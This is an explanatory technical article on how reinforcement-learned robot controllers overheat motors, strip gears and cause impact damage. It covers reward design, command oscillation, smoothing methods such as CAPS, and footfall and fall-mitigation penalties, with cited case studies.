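# Learned controllers that wear out or damage their hardware

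## How learned controllers work and how machines wear

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained small humanoid robots to play football. During training, they found that the most dynamic gaits and kicks overloaded the robots' knees and broke the gears inside.

A learned controller is a program that runs a machine using rules found by an optimisation algorithm, rather than rules written by an engineer as in a conventional controller. The algorithm adjusts the rules to improve a score that its designers choose. If that score leaves out the machine's condition, the controller can do its task well and still strip gears, overheat motors or age a battery. Many of the documented cases of damage involve walking robots, but engineers also use learned controllers for electric drives, batteries and industrial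 plant.

### Reinforcement learning

Most learned controllers for legged robots are trained by reinforcement learning, which is optimisation by trial and error. It produces a policy, a function (today usually a small neural network) that turns sensor readings into commands many times a second. After each command, the training program computes a reward, a number that measures how well the robot is doing, and the algorithm adjusts the policy towards commands that lead to more reward over time.

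Designers usually build the reward as a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, in which each term measures one thing they care about and each weight sets how much that term counts. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) lists all five rewards and all fourteen penalties for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. At each step the policy can gain up to 5 points for matching the commanded speed, and it loses 0.0005 points per newton-metre of joint torque. If all twelve joints pulled with 10 newton-metres, it would lose 0.06 points. A policy will use extra torque whenever doing so gains more points than it loses. Another penalty, meant to soften footfalls and lower the risk of hardware damage, is 0.00002 times the square of the force on each foot, so the policy loses 0.2 points when a foot lands with 100 newtons and 1.8 points when it lands with 300. Penalties that stand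 for the condition of the equipment, like this one, are health terms.

Training runs in episodes, separate attempts that start from a reset and end at a time limit or some decisive event. In the football work, an episode ended with a goal or after 50 seconds. Within an episode, the algorithm maximises a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set γ to 0.99 and had the policy act 50 times a second. Then a penalty one second away keeps about 60% of its weight, and one ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. After a minute, less than one ten-trillionth of the weight is left, so training effectively ignores any harm that takes longer than that to appear.

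Nearly all of this training happens in simulation, where a robot can fall without being damaged. Engineers trained the Go1 policy on 4,096 simulated robots at once, using a single graphics card, for about three hours. They then copy the finished policy onto the real machine, often with no further learning. The policy seldom behaves exactly as it did in the simulator, and roboticists call the difference the sim-to-real gap. Engineers usually prepare for this gap with domain randomisation, which varies friction, masses and other physical parameters during training so that the policy tolerates a range of machines.

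### From the policy to the motor

A legged robot's policy usually outputs a target angle for each joint instead of setting motor torque directly. A faster controller at the motor then converts the target into current and torque. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard arrangement and gives typical rates of 50 to 200 updates a second for the policy and 200 to 1,000 for the motor controller. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), for instance, the policy sends twelve joint targets 50 times a second to a feedback loop that runs 200 times a second.

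The feedback loop calculates torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint to its target, and the second like a damper that resists motion. With the gains used in the Go1 work (k_p = 20 and k_d = 0.5), a stationary joint half a radian (about 29 degrees) from its target receives a torque of 10 newton-metres. The policy therefore controls force only indirectly, through the joint's distance from its target, and a target far out of reach produces a large torque. Engineers can build protection into this stage. For example, the controller in *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) changes the targets near the end of a joint's travel so that the spring term stops pulling the joint towards the hard stop.

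### What fails inside an actuator

An actuator moves one joint. The prototype in *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) has the usual parts: a stator wound with copper wire, a rotor that turns inside the stator's magnetic field, a planetary gearbox that reduces the rotor's speed and increases its torque, bearings, a housing and electronics that regulate current. In most legged robots, the rotor carries permanent magnets.

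Heat attacks the windings and the magnets. Current in a wire produces heat in proportion to its square (Joule heating), and in these motors torque is roughly proportional to current, so heat grows with the square of torque. Twice the torque means four times the heat. In the thermal model that Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, fitted to a Unitree Go2, a newer relative of the Go1, the Joule heat of one motor is

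P = k τ² (1 + α(T − 25 °C)),

where τ is the torque, T the motor's temperature, and k and α are constants measured on the robot. The bracket is there because copper's resistance rises as it warms, so a hot motor gives off more heat for the same work. Speed does not appear in the formula at all. A robot that stands still in a crouch does no mechanical work, yet its knee motors heat up all the same.

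Since heat takes time to build up, a motor has two torque ratings. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) defines peak torque as a burst of under half a second and continuous torque as what the joint can sustain without reducing output to prevent overheating. A policy that routinely works at peak torque will overheat the motor. Heat breaks down the varnish that insulates the windings until neighbouring turns short-circuit, and magnets that get too hot permanently lose part of their strength. A safety cut-out usually acts before this damage occurs; the Go2, for example, shuts itself down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. Overheating therefore stops robots more often than it breaks them, although *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) warns that sustained overheating can damage the hardware.

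Gear teeth fail through shock and fatigue. Frey and colleagues report that when a four-legged robot runs, the ground pushes back with up to three times its body weight. Part of each impact travels up the leg into the gearbox. A high gear ratio makes this worse because the rotor's inertia, as felt at the foot, grows with the square of the ratio, so the joint cannot give way quickly and the teeth take the impact. But a high ratio also lets the motor turn faster for the same joint speed, run more efficiently and stay cooler, according to *AGILOped* (2025), which describes an open-source humanoid. That robot gets a peak of 40 newton-metres from a small motor with a 1:36 gearbox, at half the weight of a flat motor with a 1:7 gearbox and similar peak torque. Designers who use a high ratio to protect the windings from heat may have to worry more about the teeth.

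Fatigue is the growth of cracks under loads that would do no visible harm if they came once. For many metals the number of load cycles to failure, N, follows a power law,

N = C / Sᵐ,

where S is the size of the load and C and m depend on the material and the shape of the part. The exponent m is what matters for control. If it is 3, doubling the load leaves an eighth of the life; if it is 9, about one five-hundredth. Some steels also have a fatigue limit, a load below which the cycles can go on indefinitely. Real machines see loads of many sizes, and engineers add them up with Miner's rule: if a part undergoes nᵢ cycles at a load it could survive Nᵢ times, the damage is

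D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …,

and failure is due when D reaches about 1. Take a gear that would last ten million ordinary steps, with m equal to 9. A million ordinary steps use up a tenth of its life. Ten thousand landings at twice the load use up another half, although they make up only 1% of the contacts. Miner's rule ignores the order in which loads arrive, which does matter in real metal, so its results are estimates. The lesson for a controller survives the imprecision: a few hard blows can outweigh everything else the robot does. Heat depends on the average of squared torque, fatigue on the peaks, and a gait can be easy on one and ruinous for the other.

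Bearings wear out under the same kind of law. The usual exponent for ball bearings is 3, so their life depends less on rare peaks and more on sustained load. Structural parts also suffer fatigue. Haarnoja and colleagues feared fatigue breakages in the hip joints of their football robots, so they changed the joints to spread sideways loads more evenly.

Batteries wear out as well as mechanical parts. A lithium-ion cell loses capacity over time, faster when it is kept hot or fully charged, and loses more with every charge cycle, especially when the cycles are deep or the currents high. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes how designers of humanoids have to trade capacity and charging speed against the number of cycles the battery will last.

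### Why an optimiser spends wear

Suppose a robot's owner wants to maximize task performance minus a penalty λ for each unit of damage. Training on the task score alone sets λ to zero, so a correctly working algorithm ranks a gait that scores 101 and ruins the gearbox in a month above one that scores 100 and lets the gearbox last for years. Ignoring wear does harm whenever the behavior that improves performance also increases wear. This is often the case, because speed, acceleration and hard kicks all involve more torque and impact.

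Adding a penalty for wear to the reward is difficult because wear develops too slowly to give training much signal. Ségas and colleagues calculate that 10 extra watts in a motor raise its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. An episode of a few seconds ends before the motor has warmed much, and a fatigue crack may take months to develop.

Wear is also mostly unmeasured. The Go1 policy receives 48 numbers at each step, covering the body's motion, the user's command, the joints' angles and speeds, and the previous action. These don't include temperature or the condition of the gear teeth, and ordinary robots have no sensor for the latter.

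The simulator also starts every episode with an undamaged robot. Even research on worn robots tends to treat wear as something that happens regardless of how the robot moves. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the policy's commands by it, so a value of 0.5 halves the commands to that joint. The training program draws these values at random. A policy trained this way learns to move well with worn joints, but it cannot learn to avoid wearing them out, because its movements never lower a joint's health.

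Evaluations in research papers commonly report how many trials succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the success counts for two humanoid systems do not show how either would perform over a working shift.

The football robots offer some direct evidence that the damage came from a missing penalty rather than from the demands of the game. Haarnoja and colleagues added a penalty on torque peaks at the knee, along with a reward for staying upright, and trained again. The new policies rarely broke knee gears and played almost as well, which suggests that a gentler way of playing had been possible all along with little loss of performance. The evidence is limited because both terms were added at the same time and "rarely" is imprecise.

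A learned controller can be gentler on hardware than a manufacturer's controller. In an outdoor test described in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026), the manufacturer's controller drove the hip motors to their 85 °C limit, while under a learned policy their temperatures levelled off between 42 and 62 °C. Designers also usually set λ above zero. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) lists penalties on joint acceleration and foot impact among the common reward terms. However, those penalties are meant to prevent jitter and stomping, and their weights may not reflect the cost of a gearbox.

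### Three causes of damage

People who report a broken robot often blame "the learning", which runs together three different causes with different remedies.

A controller can learn by trial and error on the hardware itself. To discover better behaviour, the learning algorithm has to try new commands, and the standard method adds random noise to every command. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the resulting jerky motion on three real robots and warns that it adds wear and can damage motors. Smoother noise could reduce the jerking, but its benefit to real hardware remains to be shown, because the more recent tests in *Fade to... Red?* (2026) ran only in simulation. For *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues built a small 3D-printed walking robot for this kind of learning and rewarded it only for progress. They cut the opening phase of purely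 random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly to spare the machine. During development they still saw worn foot tips, a fractured hip cover, cracked leg housings and worn plastic gears. One leg broke during a learning run, though a missing screw may have contributed.

Mechanical design can address this cause. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Atari* that a robot operating a game controller learned non-stop for weeks without a mechanical failure. Every moving part of the robot runs on bearings. However, a joystick does not subject a robot to impacts as the ground does.

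A flawed final policy is a different problem. The noise is gone, but the behaviour that training selected harms the machine every time it runs. The broken knees are one example. Another is a learned walking policy that Ségas and colleagues used for comparison. A Go2 running this policy with a 5 kg load, which was within the policy's training range, overheated and shut down after 19 minutes. More training on the same reward would not help, because that reward led training to select this gait.

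The remaining cause is use beyond the conditions of training, such as a heavier load, rougher ground or a hotter day. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, for example, trained their policy to act 50 times a second, then ran it at 100 on the robot because it looked more agile and stable. They report no harm from it, but Javed and colleagues found that even small differences between training and deployment can badly degrade a policy's performance. Wear itself creates such differences, so a policy that wears down its actuators may end up controlling a machine unlike the one it trained on. On a simulated two-legged robot with severely weakened joints, Zhang and colleagues measured an average score of 3.94 for an ordinary policy and 40.50 for one that estimated the health of each joint.

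Some failures fit two of these descriptions. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Unitree G1 humanoids broke when their motors overheated during data collection. The policies were already trained, so exploration noise was not the cause, but either the motions themselves or the long sessions of repeating them could have been. The cause of the Go2's overheating is equally unclear, because its load was within the training range but it walked continuously for 19 minutes, far longer than any training episode.

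## Rapidly oscillating commands

Learned policies often send commands that jump up and down many times a second, even when the machine is barely moving. A robot doing this can look steady because its body is too heavy to follow such fast changes, but the current in its motors does follow them.

### Why policies oscillate

Many rewards contain no term for smoothness. If a policy earns points only for staying close to a target, a jittery command earns as much as a steady one with the same error. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, El Mabsout and Mancuso (2021) showed that policies can learn to oscillate even in a toy problem. The policy has to make a number follow a target, and each action changes the number by the size of the action, so the ideal action is the remaining error. Although the problem had no noise or complicated physics, the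 trained policies pushed almost fully one way, overshot and pushed back.

Bang-bang control uses only the most extreme commands, and for some problems it is the best possible strategy. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) use optimal control theory to explain why in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* Suppose a command *a* can take any value from −1 to 1 and the machine responds in proportion to it. At each instant the command then contributes *q* × *a* to the total reward, where *q* measures how much a positive push helps from then on. If the reward includes no penalty on commands, the best choice is 1 whenever *q* is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, and a command in between is never better. A penalty proportional to the size of the command only adds zero as a third option. With a penalty of *a*², the best command becomes *q*/2 (up to the limits), so moderate commands can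 be the best choice.

The same researchers tested this on simulated benchmark tasks with four learning algorithms. On most tasks, policies restricted to the two extreme values of each command did about as well as ordinary policies, which could use any value. The ordinary policies also tended to end up using the extremes.

A bang-bang controller can make a large movement with few switches. Swinging a heavy arm across a room might take only one. Holding the machine still requires rapid switching, because a policy with only two commands can produce a small average force only by alternating between them. On a task where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, Seyde and colleagues found that ordinary policies used extreme commands for the swing and near-zero ones for balancing. Policies restricted to the two extreme commands also balanced the pole, but they incurred the task's penalty on large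 commands the whole time.

Sensor noise adds to the problem. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rate at which a command changes as

da/dt = J × (ds/dt + dε/dt),

where s is the true state of the machine, ε the sensor noise and J the network's sensitivity, meaning how far its output moves for a small change in its input. If J is 50, a flicker of 0.01 in a sensor reading moves the command by 0.5. A policy trained in a simulator without noise has little reason to keep J small in directions in which the simulated state never moves.

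Exploration noise makes oscillation harder to train away. Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019), in *Neuroflight*, point out that noisy commands oscillate anyway, so a reward for smoothness has to be based on a trend within the jitter. They also found that cutting off the random commands at the motors' limits, the usual practice, contributed significantly to the oscillation. The finished policy runs without the noise, but training with it still affects how the policy behaves.

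A high command rate seems to make the oscillation worse. Mysore and colleagues found that networks learned rougher behaviour when they could send commands much faster than the machine could respond.

### From oscillation to heat and wear

Suppose a motor needs an average current of 1 amp. At a steady 1 amp, the heat in the windings is proportional to 1² = 1. If the current alternates equally between 0 and 2 amps, the average torque is the same but the heat is proportional to (0² + 2²)/2 = 2. If it alternates between −1 and 3 amps, the heat is five times that of the steady current. The extra energy comes from the battery and does no useful work.

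On a drone, the motor also has to speed up or slow down its propeller each time the command swings. Koch and colleagues describe how this draws excessive current into the windings and can burn out the motor.

On legged robots, the feedback loop between the policy and the motor passes on much of the jitter. With the Go1's gain of 20 newton-metres per radian, a 0.1-radian jump in the target immediately changes the torque by 2 newton-metres. If the torque changes direction, the gear teeth cross the small gap between them and strike on their other side. A policy that acts 50 times a second can make the teeth strike each side 25 times a second, or 90,000 times an hour.

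It is uncertain how much this shortens gear life, because small knocks cause far less fatigue than hard landings. Ahn and colleagues list mechanical wear among the harms of oscillation but did not measure it. The drone experiments below measured current, not wear, and racing drones have no gears because their propellers sit directly on the motor shafts.

### The Boston University quadrotor

The best-documented case involves Neuroflight, software that Koch and colleagues at Boston University developed to fly a 432-gram racing drone. Such drones normally use a PID controller, a hand-tuned formula based on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Neuroflight replaced this formula with a small neural network that set the power of all four motors. The project page dates the first stable flight to 14 November 2018.

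An earlier version of Koch and colleagues' training program rewarded only accurate rotation. They compare the resulting policies to an over-tuned PID controller that is always correcting itself. They therefore added a reward for keeping each motor's command close to the previous one. This reward applied only once the drone was near its target rotation, so that it would not slow the initial response. They also added a reward for low motor power. In simulation, the average change between successive commands fell by 88%. The real drone performed rolls, flips and dives, but its tracking error was 15 degrees per second, compared with about 3 in simulation.

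Koch later built a more accurate simulated drone and a reward with five parts. The policies flew smoothly in simulation, but *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one out of dozens could control the real drone. That policy drew 22.87 amps on average, nearly three times as much as a tuned PID controller, and its motors ran so hot that the researchers had to limit their tests.

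They blamed the oscillation on the reward. It subtracted up to 100 points for a sudden change in a command, added up to 1,000 for low power and multiplied some violations by a billion, so its conflicting terms were on very different scales. Their replacement, RE+AL, scores tracking, smoothness and thrust from 0 to 1 and combines the scores with a geometric mean. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 then give 0.46, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary average, so a policy gains less by neglecting one aim for the others. RE+AL also gives the policy its previous command, because a policy can hardly limit the change from a value it does not receive.

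Every policy trained this way could fly the drone, but with some policies the drone sometimes lurched in another direction when the pilot asked for a quick turn to the left or right. The researchers stopped training after about a million steps because longer training seemed to make the commands noisier on the real drone, although their data on this were incomplete.

### CAPS

The group's other follow-up, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), does not change the reward. A reward influences a policy only through the algorithm's estimate of how much reward each action will bring, and this estimate can be wrong. The training program can calculate smoothness from the network's outputs, without an estimate.

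At each update, the program takes a state s_t from the training data and computes the policy's command, π(s_t). It then computes the command for the state that came next, s_(t+1), and measures the distance between the two:

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖.

This is the temporal term, which favours similar commands at successive moments. For the spatial term, the program adds a little random noise to s_t to create a nearby state s̄, and compares the commands again:

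L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖.

The spatial term favours similar commands in similar states, which makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise and to errors in the simulator. Finally, the program subtracts both terms from the algorithm's usual objective J and adjusts the network to increase

J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S,

where the weights λ_T and λ_S set how strongly each term counts.

To compare policies, Mysore and colleagues split each command signal into frequencies with a Fourier transform and computed

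Sm = 2/(n f_s) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + M_n f_n),

where f_s is the number of samples per second and M_i the strength of the signal at frequency f_i. An oscillation at 200 cycles a second counts 20 times as much as an equally strong one at 10. Lower scores are smoother, but scores from different tasks are not comparable.

They first trained 11 policies for each combination of four simulated tasks and four algorithms. CAPS improved average smoothness in every combination. It often reduced the reward somewhat on the simpler tasks, because the smoother policies took longer to reach their goals. For the drone, they trained ten policies with different random seeds, and all ten flew. The table combines their flight results with those for RE+AL.

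| Controller on the real drone | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Best Neuroflight policy | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 | 5.86 |
| CAPS, temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| CAPS, spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 |

The drop from 22.87 to 4.86 amps is the "almost 80%" cut in power consumption that CAPS is known for. That figure comes from a comparison with a single, unusually wasteful policy trained with a different reward. Compared with the PID controller, the cut is about 40%. The researchers tested CAPS itself more cleanly in simulation, where they trained policies on tracking error alone, with and without the two terms. Adding the terms reduced the smoothness score from 0.376 to 0.002.

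With CAPS, the drone had nearly twice the tracking error it had with the Neuroflight policy, but the pilot found this acceptable. RE+AL achieved most of the saving and tracked better than any other controller in the table, so smoothness does not always have to reduce accuracy. The current varied too much between policies to tell whether CAPS or RE+AL uses less.

### Other remedies and their costs

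The most common remedy is an action-rate penalty, a reward term that penalizes the squared difference between successive commands, (a_t − a_(t−1))². It is easy to add but discourages quick movements that the task needs. An action-acceleration penalty instead penalizes changes in the rate of change, (a_t − 2a_(t−1) + a_(t−2))². If a command rises steadily by 0.1 per step, the rate penalty is 0.01 at each step and the acceleration penalty is zero. If the command flips between −1 and 1 at every step, the penalties are 4 and 16. Acceleration penalties therefore discourage fast, steady motion less, but they still discourage a sudden start, such as a step to catch a fall.

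Such penalties can have unwanted effects. When Koch and colleagues penalised the number of oscillations or the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the output could become a slow square wave unless they also penalised the wave's height. Seyde and colleagues found that penalties on large commands can limit exploration and keep the policy from finding a good solution. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting that action-rate penalties can increase oscillation when a task rarely gives rewards.

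A low-pass filter smooths commands after they leave the network. DeepMind's football robots used

u_t = 0.8u_(t−1) + 0.2a_t,

where a_t is the policy's output and u_t the command that reaches the motor controller. An output that flips between −1 and 1 at every step comes out at one ninth of its size. The price is delay. If the policy suddenly asks for a new position, the filter passes on 20% of the change at the first step, 49% by the third and 89% by the tenth. At 50 commands a second, ten steps take a fifth of a second, which is a long time for a robot that is falling over.

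Adding a filter to a finished policy is risky, because the machine no longer responds as it did in training. When Mysore and colleagues did this on their toy problem, two kinds of filter caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place is also difficult. The next movement then depends on earlier commands as well as the present one, so the policy needs the earlier commands as inputs. Mysore and colleagues got this to work on simple tasks but not on the drone. A filter can work on real hardware, though, as it did on the football robots.

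Smoother exploration noise helps only while a machine is learning. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* makes the noise a function of the robot's state and changes that function only after a set number of steps, instead of drawing new noise for every command. Similar states then get similar noise, so the joints drift instead of shaking. The trained policy can still respond at full speed, but it can also oscillate if the reward allows it. The robot also tries fewer abrupt movements during training, so it may miss a useful one.

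Engineers can also limit how sharply the network responds by imposing a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes methods that build the limit into the network from those, like CAPS, that add a penalty to the training loss. A built-in limit is stricter, but it restricts the response to a real stumble as much as the response to noise. One such design, LipsNet, also has to calculate its own sensitivity for every command, which takes computing time on the robot.

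### Comparisons from 2026

By late 2026, researchers had proposed many successors to CAPS. Ahn and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent comparisons, testing six smoothing methods on five simulated tasks with two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and training ten policies for each setting. CAPS gave uneven results. On a simulated two-legged walker, it cut the smoothness score (lower is smoother) from 1.68 to 0.51 with PPO, but only from 1.27 to 1.18 with SAC. LipsNet++, a later version of LipsNet, made a simulated four-legged robot much smoother under PPO but reduced a one-legged hopper's reward by almost 30%.

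The paper's own method, CATS, drops the spatial term and steadily increases the weight of the temporal term from zero during training, so that the policy learns the task first and then learns to do it smoothly. CATS cut the smoothness score by 63% on average, and it was the only method that never lowered the average reward on the three walking and hopping tasks. The gradual increase mattered on the four-legged robot trained with SAC, where applying the full penalty from the start lowered the reward from 3,656 to 2,572, while CATS raised it to 4,251.

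The temporal term alone can make a policy less sensitive to noise, because two different states often lead to the same next state. The term pulls the commands for both states towards the command for that next state, and so towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between two such commands is at most twice the average squared temporal penalty. The effect weakens where neighbouring states seldom lead to the same next state.

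The comparison probably favors CATS somewhat, because the researchers tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for these tests but ran CAPS and the other three methods with settings taken from earlier work.

They also tested PPO alone, PPO with CAPS and PPO with CATS on a real Franka robot arm. In simulation, all three reliably brought the hand to within 10 centimetres of a target and held it there for a second. On the real arm, the unsmoothed policies shook and did this for only 3 of 36 targets, compared with 18 for CAPS and 26 for CATS. Smoothing improved performance here because a shaking arm cannot hold a position. In a second task, placing a cube, the three succeeded in 4, 6 and 5 of 10 attempts respectively, which is too few attempts to show which was best.

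Smoothing helps less in some settings. In a simulated driving test, *ZAPS-DA* (2026) found that CAPS made driving gentler and helped more cars reach their destinations, but did not significantly reduce crashes. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) studied policies trained only on a fixed set of recordings. The nearby states that CAPS generates may fall outside those recordings, and smoothing can make the policy worse, especially when the recordings show expert behaviour with little variation.

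Researchers have also begun to modify the critic instead of the policy. The critic is the network that, in many algorithms, estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. If its estimate is highest for a high command in one state and for a much lower one in the next, the policy will learn to jump between them. *POISE* (2026) therefore smooths how the critic's estimate changes with the command, without constraining the policy itself.

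## Impacts that break gears and joints

Smooth motor commands can still bring a robot's foot down hard. The shock of a landing, kick or fall can load the gears more heavily than the motor ever does, but it is so brief that it hardly changes the average torque.

### How a blow reaches the gears

When a robot's foot lands, the ground stops it within milliseconds. The force bends the knee, which drives the gearbox backwards and speeds up the motor's rotor. The rotor's inertia resists this acceleration, which loads the gear teeth.

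The football robots' motors illustrate the size of this load. In the model that Haarnoja and colleagues fitted to them, a motor produces at most 4.1 newton-metres, and its moving parts have an effective inertia of 0.045 kg m² at the joint. If a landing changes the knee's speed by 2 radians per second within 10 milliseconds, speeding up these parts takes 0.045 × 2 / 0.01 = 9 newton-metres, more than twice the motor's maximum. Because this torque comes from the ground, software that estimates torque from the motor's current can miss it.

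Now suppose the knee carries 2 newton-metres for the rest of a half-second step. The peak raises the average torque only from 2 to 2.14 newton-metres. But if the teeth follow the fatigue law with an exponent of 9, one load of 9 newton-metres does as much damage as about 750,000 loads of 2. The football policy sends a command every 25 milliseconds, so the peak can be over before the next command. The policy can only prevent the peak by moving differently before contact.

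*Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) gives the impulse of a collision (its force added up over time) as

ρ = −Λv,

where v is the velocity at which the foot hits the ground and Λ the effective inertia at the foot. A controller can reduce v by slowing the foot before contact. It can also reduce Λ by landing on a bent leg, because a straight leg cannot easily fold. Designers can reduce Λ with a lower gear ratio, which is why *HOPPY* (2020), a low-cost teaching robot, has minimal gearing. With very high rotor inertia at the joints, a leg behaves as if its joints were locked. Friction in the gearbox also makes a leg worse at absorbing shocks, according to *The dynamic effect of mechanical losses of transmissions* (2021).

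### The football robots' knees

Haarnoja and colleagues' robots are 51 centimetres tall, weigh 3.5 kilograms and play one-on-one soccer. Their knee gears broke from the impact of their feet hitting the ground or the ball. The researchers added a penalty on the time integral of knee torque in excess of 5 newton-metres. A peak of 9 newton-metres lasting 0.01 seconds exceeds this threshold by 4 newton-metres, so it adds 0.04 to the integral. A steady load of 4 newton-metres adds nothing, however long it lasts.

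The threshold is above the simulated motor's maximum, so a penalty on motor torque could never have detected these peaks. The researchers instead based the penalty on the forces that the simulator calculates at the joint. Their list of rewards describes this term more loosely, as the magnitude of knee torque, and gives it a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for forward speed and 1,000 for a goal.

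They also rewarded the robots for staying within about 11.5 degrees of upright. The policies had learned to lean forward, which made them faster in simulation but often made the real robots fall. With both reward terms in place, knees rarely broke, and there was little effect on play. The robots still walked 156% faster than the manufacturer's scripted gait and took 63% less time to get up. The researchers did not publish a count of broken gears before and after the change.

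Besides altering the hip joints, Haarnoja and colleagues put 3D-printed bumpers on the front and back of the torso to soften falls, and covered the pitch with rubber tiles. They also replaced the hook-shaped sheet-metal forearms, which sometimes caught on the robot's own cables, with smoother printed ones. None of these changes strengthened the knee gears, so the reward probably did the most to protect the knees, although the rubber floor may have softened footfalls a little. The changes to the torso, forearms and hips addressed damage that a penalty on knee torque would not have prevented.

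### The broken humanoids in ASAP

Gao and colleagues trained the 1.35-metre Unitree G1 to imitate human movements, including kicks, forward jumps and jumps on one foot. They needed recordings from the real robot to correct errors in the simulator, and correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400. But the movements quickly overheated the motors, and two G1s were "broken to some extent" during the work. So the researchers settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, which were also especially hard to simulate.

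The researchers' reward penalised torque and violations of the joints' torque limits, but had no term for impact or temperature. They do not say which parts broke, but shock may have contributed as well as heat, because jumping also loads the gears. Their suggestions for future work include a "damage-aware policy" that would reduce the risk to hardware.

### Softer footsteps

A reward can penalise the force on each foot, as the Go1's did, but simulators sometimes calculate unrealistically large contact forces, and many cheap robots have no force sensors. Foot velocity is easier to work with, and for a given leg position, halving the velocity at contact halves the impulse.

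Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built a walking robot of the animated snowman for Disney. It is 88.7 centimetres tall and weighs 14.9 kilograms. Its loud footsteps spoiled the illusion, so the researchers added a penalty for each foot of

min(Δv², Δv_max²),

where Δv is the change in the foot's vertical velocity from one simulation step to the next. If a foot descending at 0.4 metres per second stops within one step, Δv² is 0.16. If it slows by 0.1 in each of four steps, the total is 0.04. The penalty therefore favours a gradual stop. The cap, Δv_max², keeps the simulator's occasional extreme values from disrupting training.

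On the real robot, the penalty lowered the mean sound level over a five-minute run by 13.5 decibels, to about 1/22 of the sound power without it. The feet also hit the ground at lower peak speeds. The gait lost some small details, such as a dip of the foot in mid-swing, but otherwise stayed close to the animators' design.

In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to walk quietly on aibo, Sony's robot dog, whose owners complain about the noise. They penalised the squared velocity of the feet at contact. They also let the policy adjust joint stiffness, and it learned to soften a leg just before landing and stiffen it again to carry the body. The policy used signals from simple switches in the feet to detect contact with the ground.

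When the researchers applied the full penalties from the start, training either failed or taught the robot to stand still. They therefore trained it to walk first, then made the foot-velocity penalty five times as large. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with jumping, where policies learned to stay on the ground to avoid landing penalties. They solved it by tolerating large errors early in training.

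In simulation, aibo's average foot contact velocity fell from 0.417 to 0.123 metres per second. The real robot was quieter than with either of Sony's commercial controllers, but it handled slopes worst. The noisy learned policy could climb a 7-degree slope, steeper than any other controller could. Training on rougher simulated ground restored roughly that climbing ability while keeping much of the noise reduction.

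Neither team measured wear. Watanabe and colleagues make no claim about it, but Müller and colleagues expect their reward to reduce it and lengthen a robot's life. The fatigue law makes this plausible, because with an exponent of 9, a 10% cut in peak load gives 2.6 times as many cycles before failure. But the sound of a footstep also depends on the floor and the sole, so the load on the gears may not fall in proportion to the noise. *QuietWalk* (2026) points out that both robots rely on foot motion as a proxy, and proposes penalising an estimate of the impact force instead.

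### Falling with less damage

A walking policy trained only to stay upright can make a fall worse. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) simulated a G1 humanoid falling after pushes of up to 750 newtons or a joint failure. An ordinary standing and walking policy caused higher contact forces and drove the joints harder into their end stops than a controller that held a fixed pose.

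The researchers first rewarded the robot for bracing itself with its arms. The policy pushed its arms out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints of a real robot. To target the damage more directly, they then penalised contact forces, large torques and collisions with the end stops. The new policy bent each arm into a triangle that could absorb some of the blow. It reduced the forces on the head, torso and pelvis but put more load on the wrists. A real G1 braced in the same way when a researcher pushed it over.

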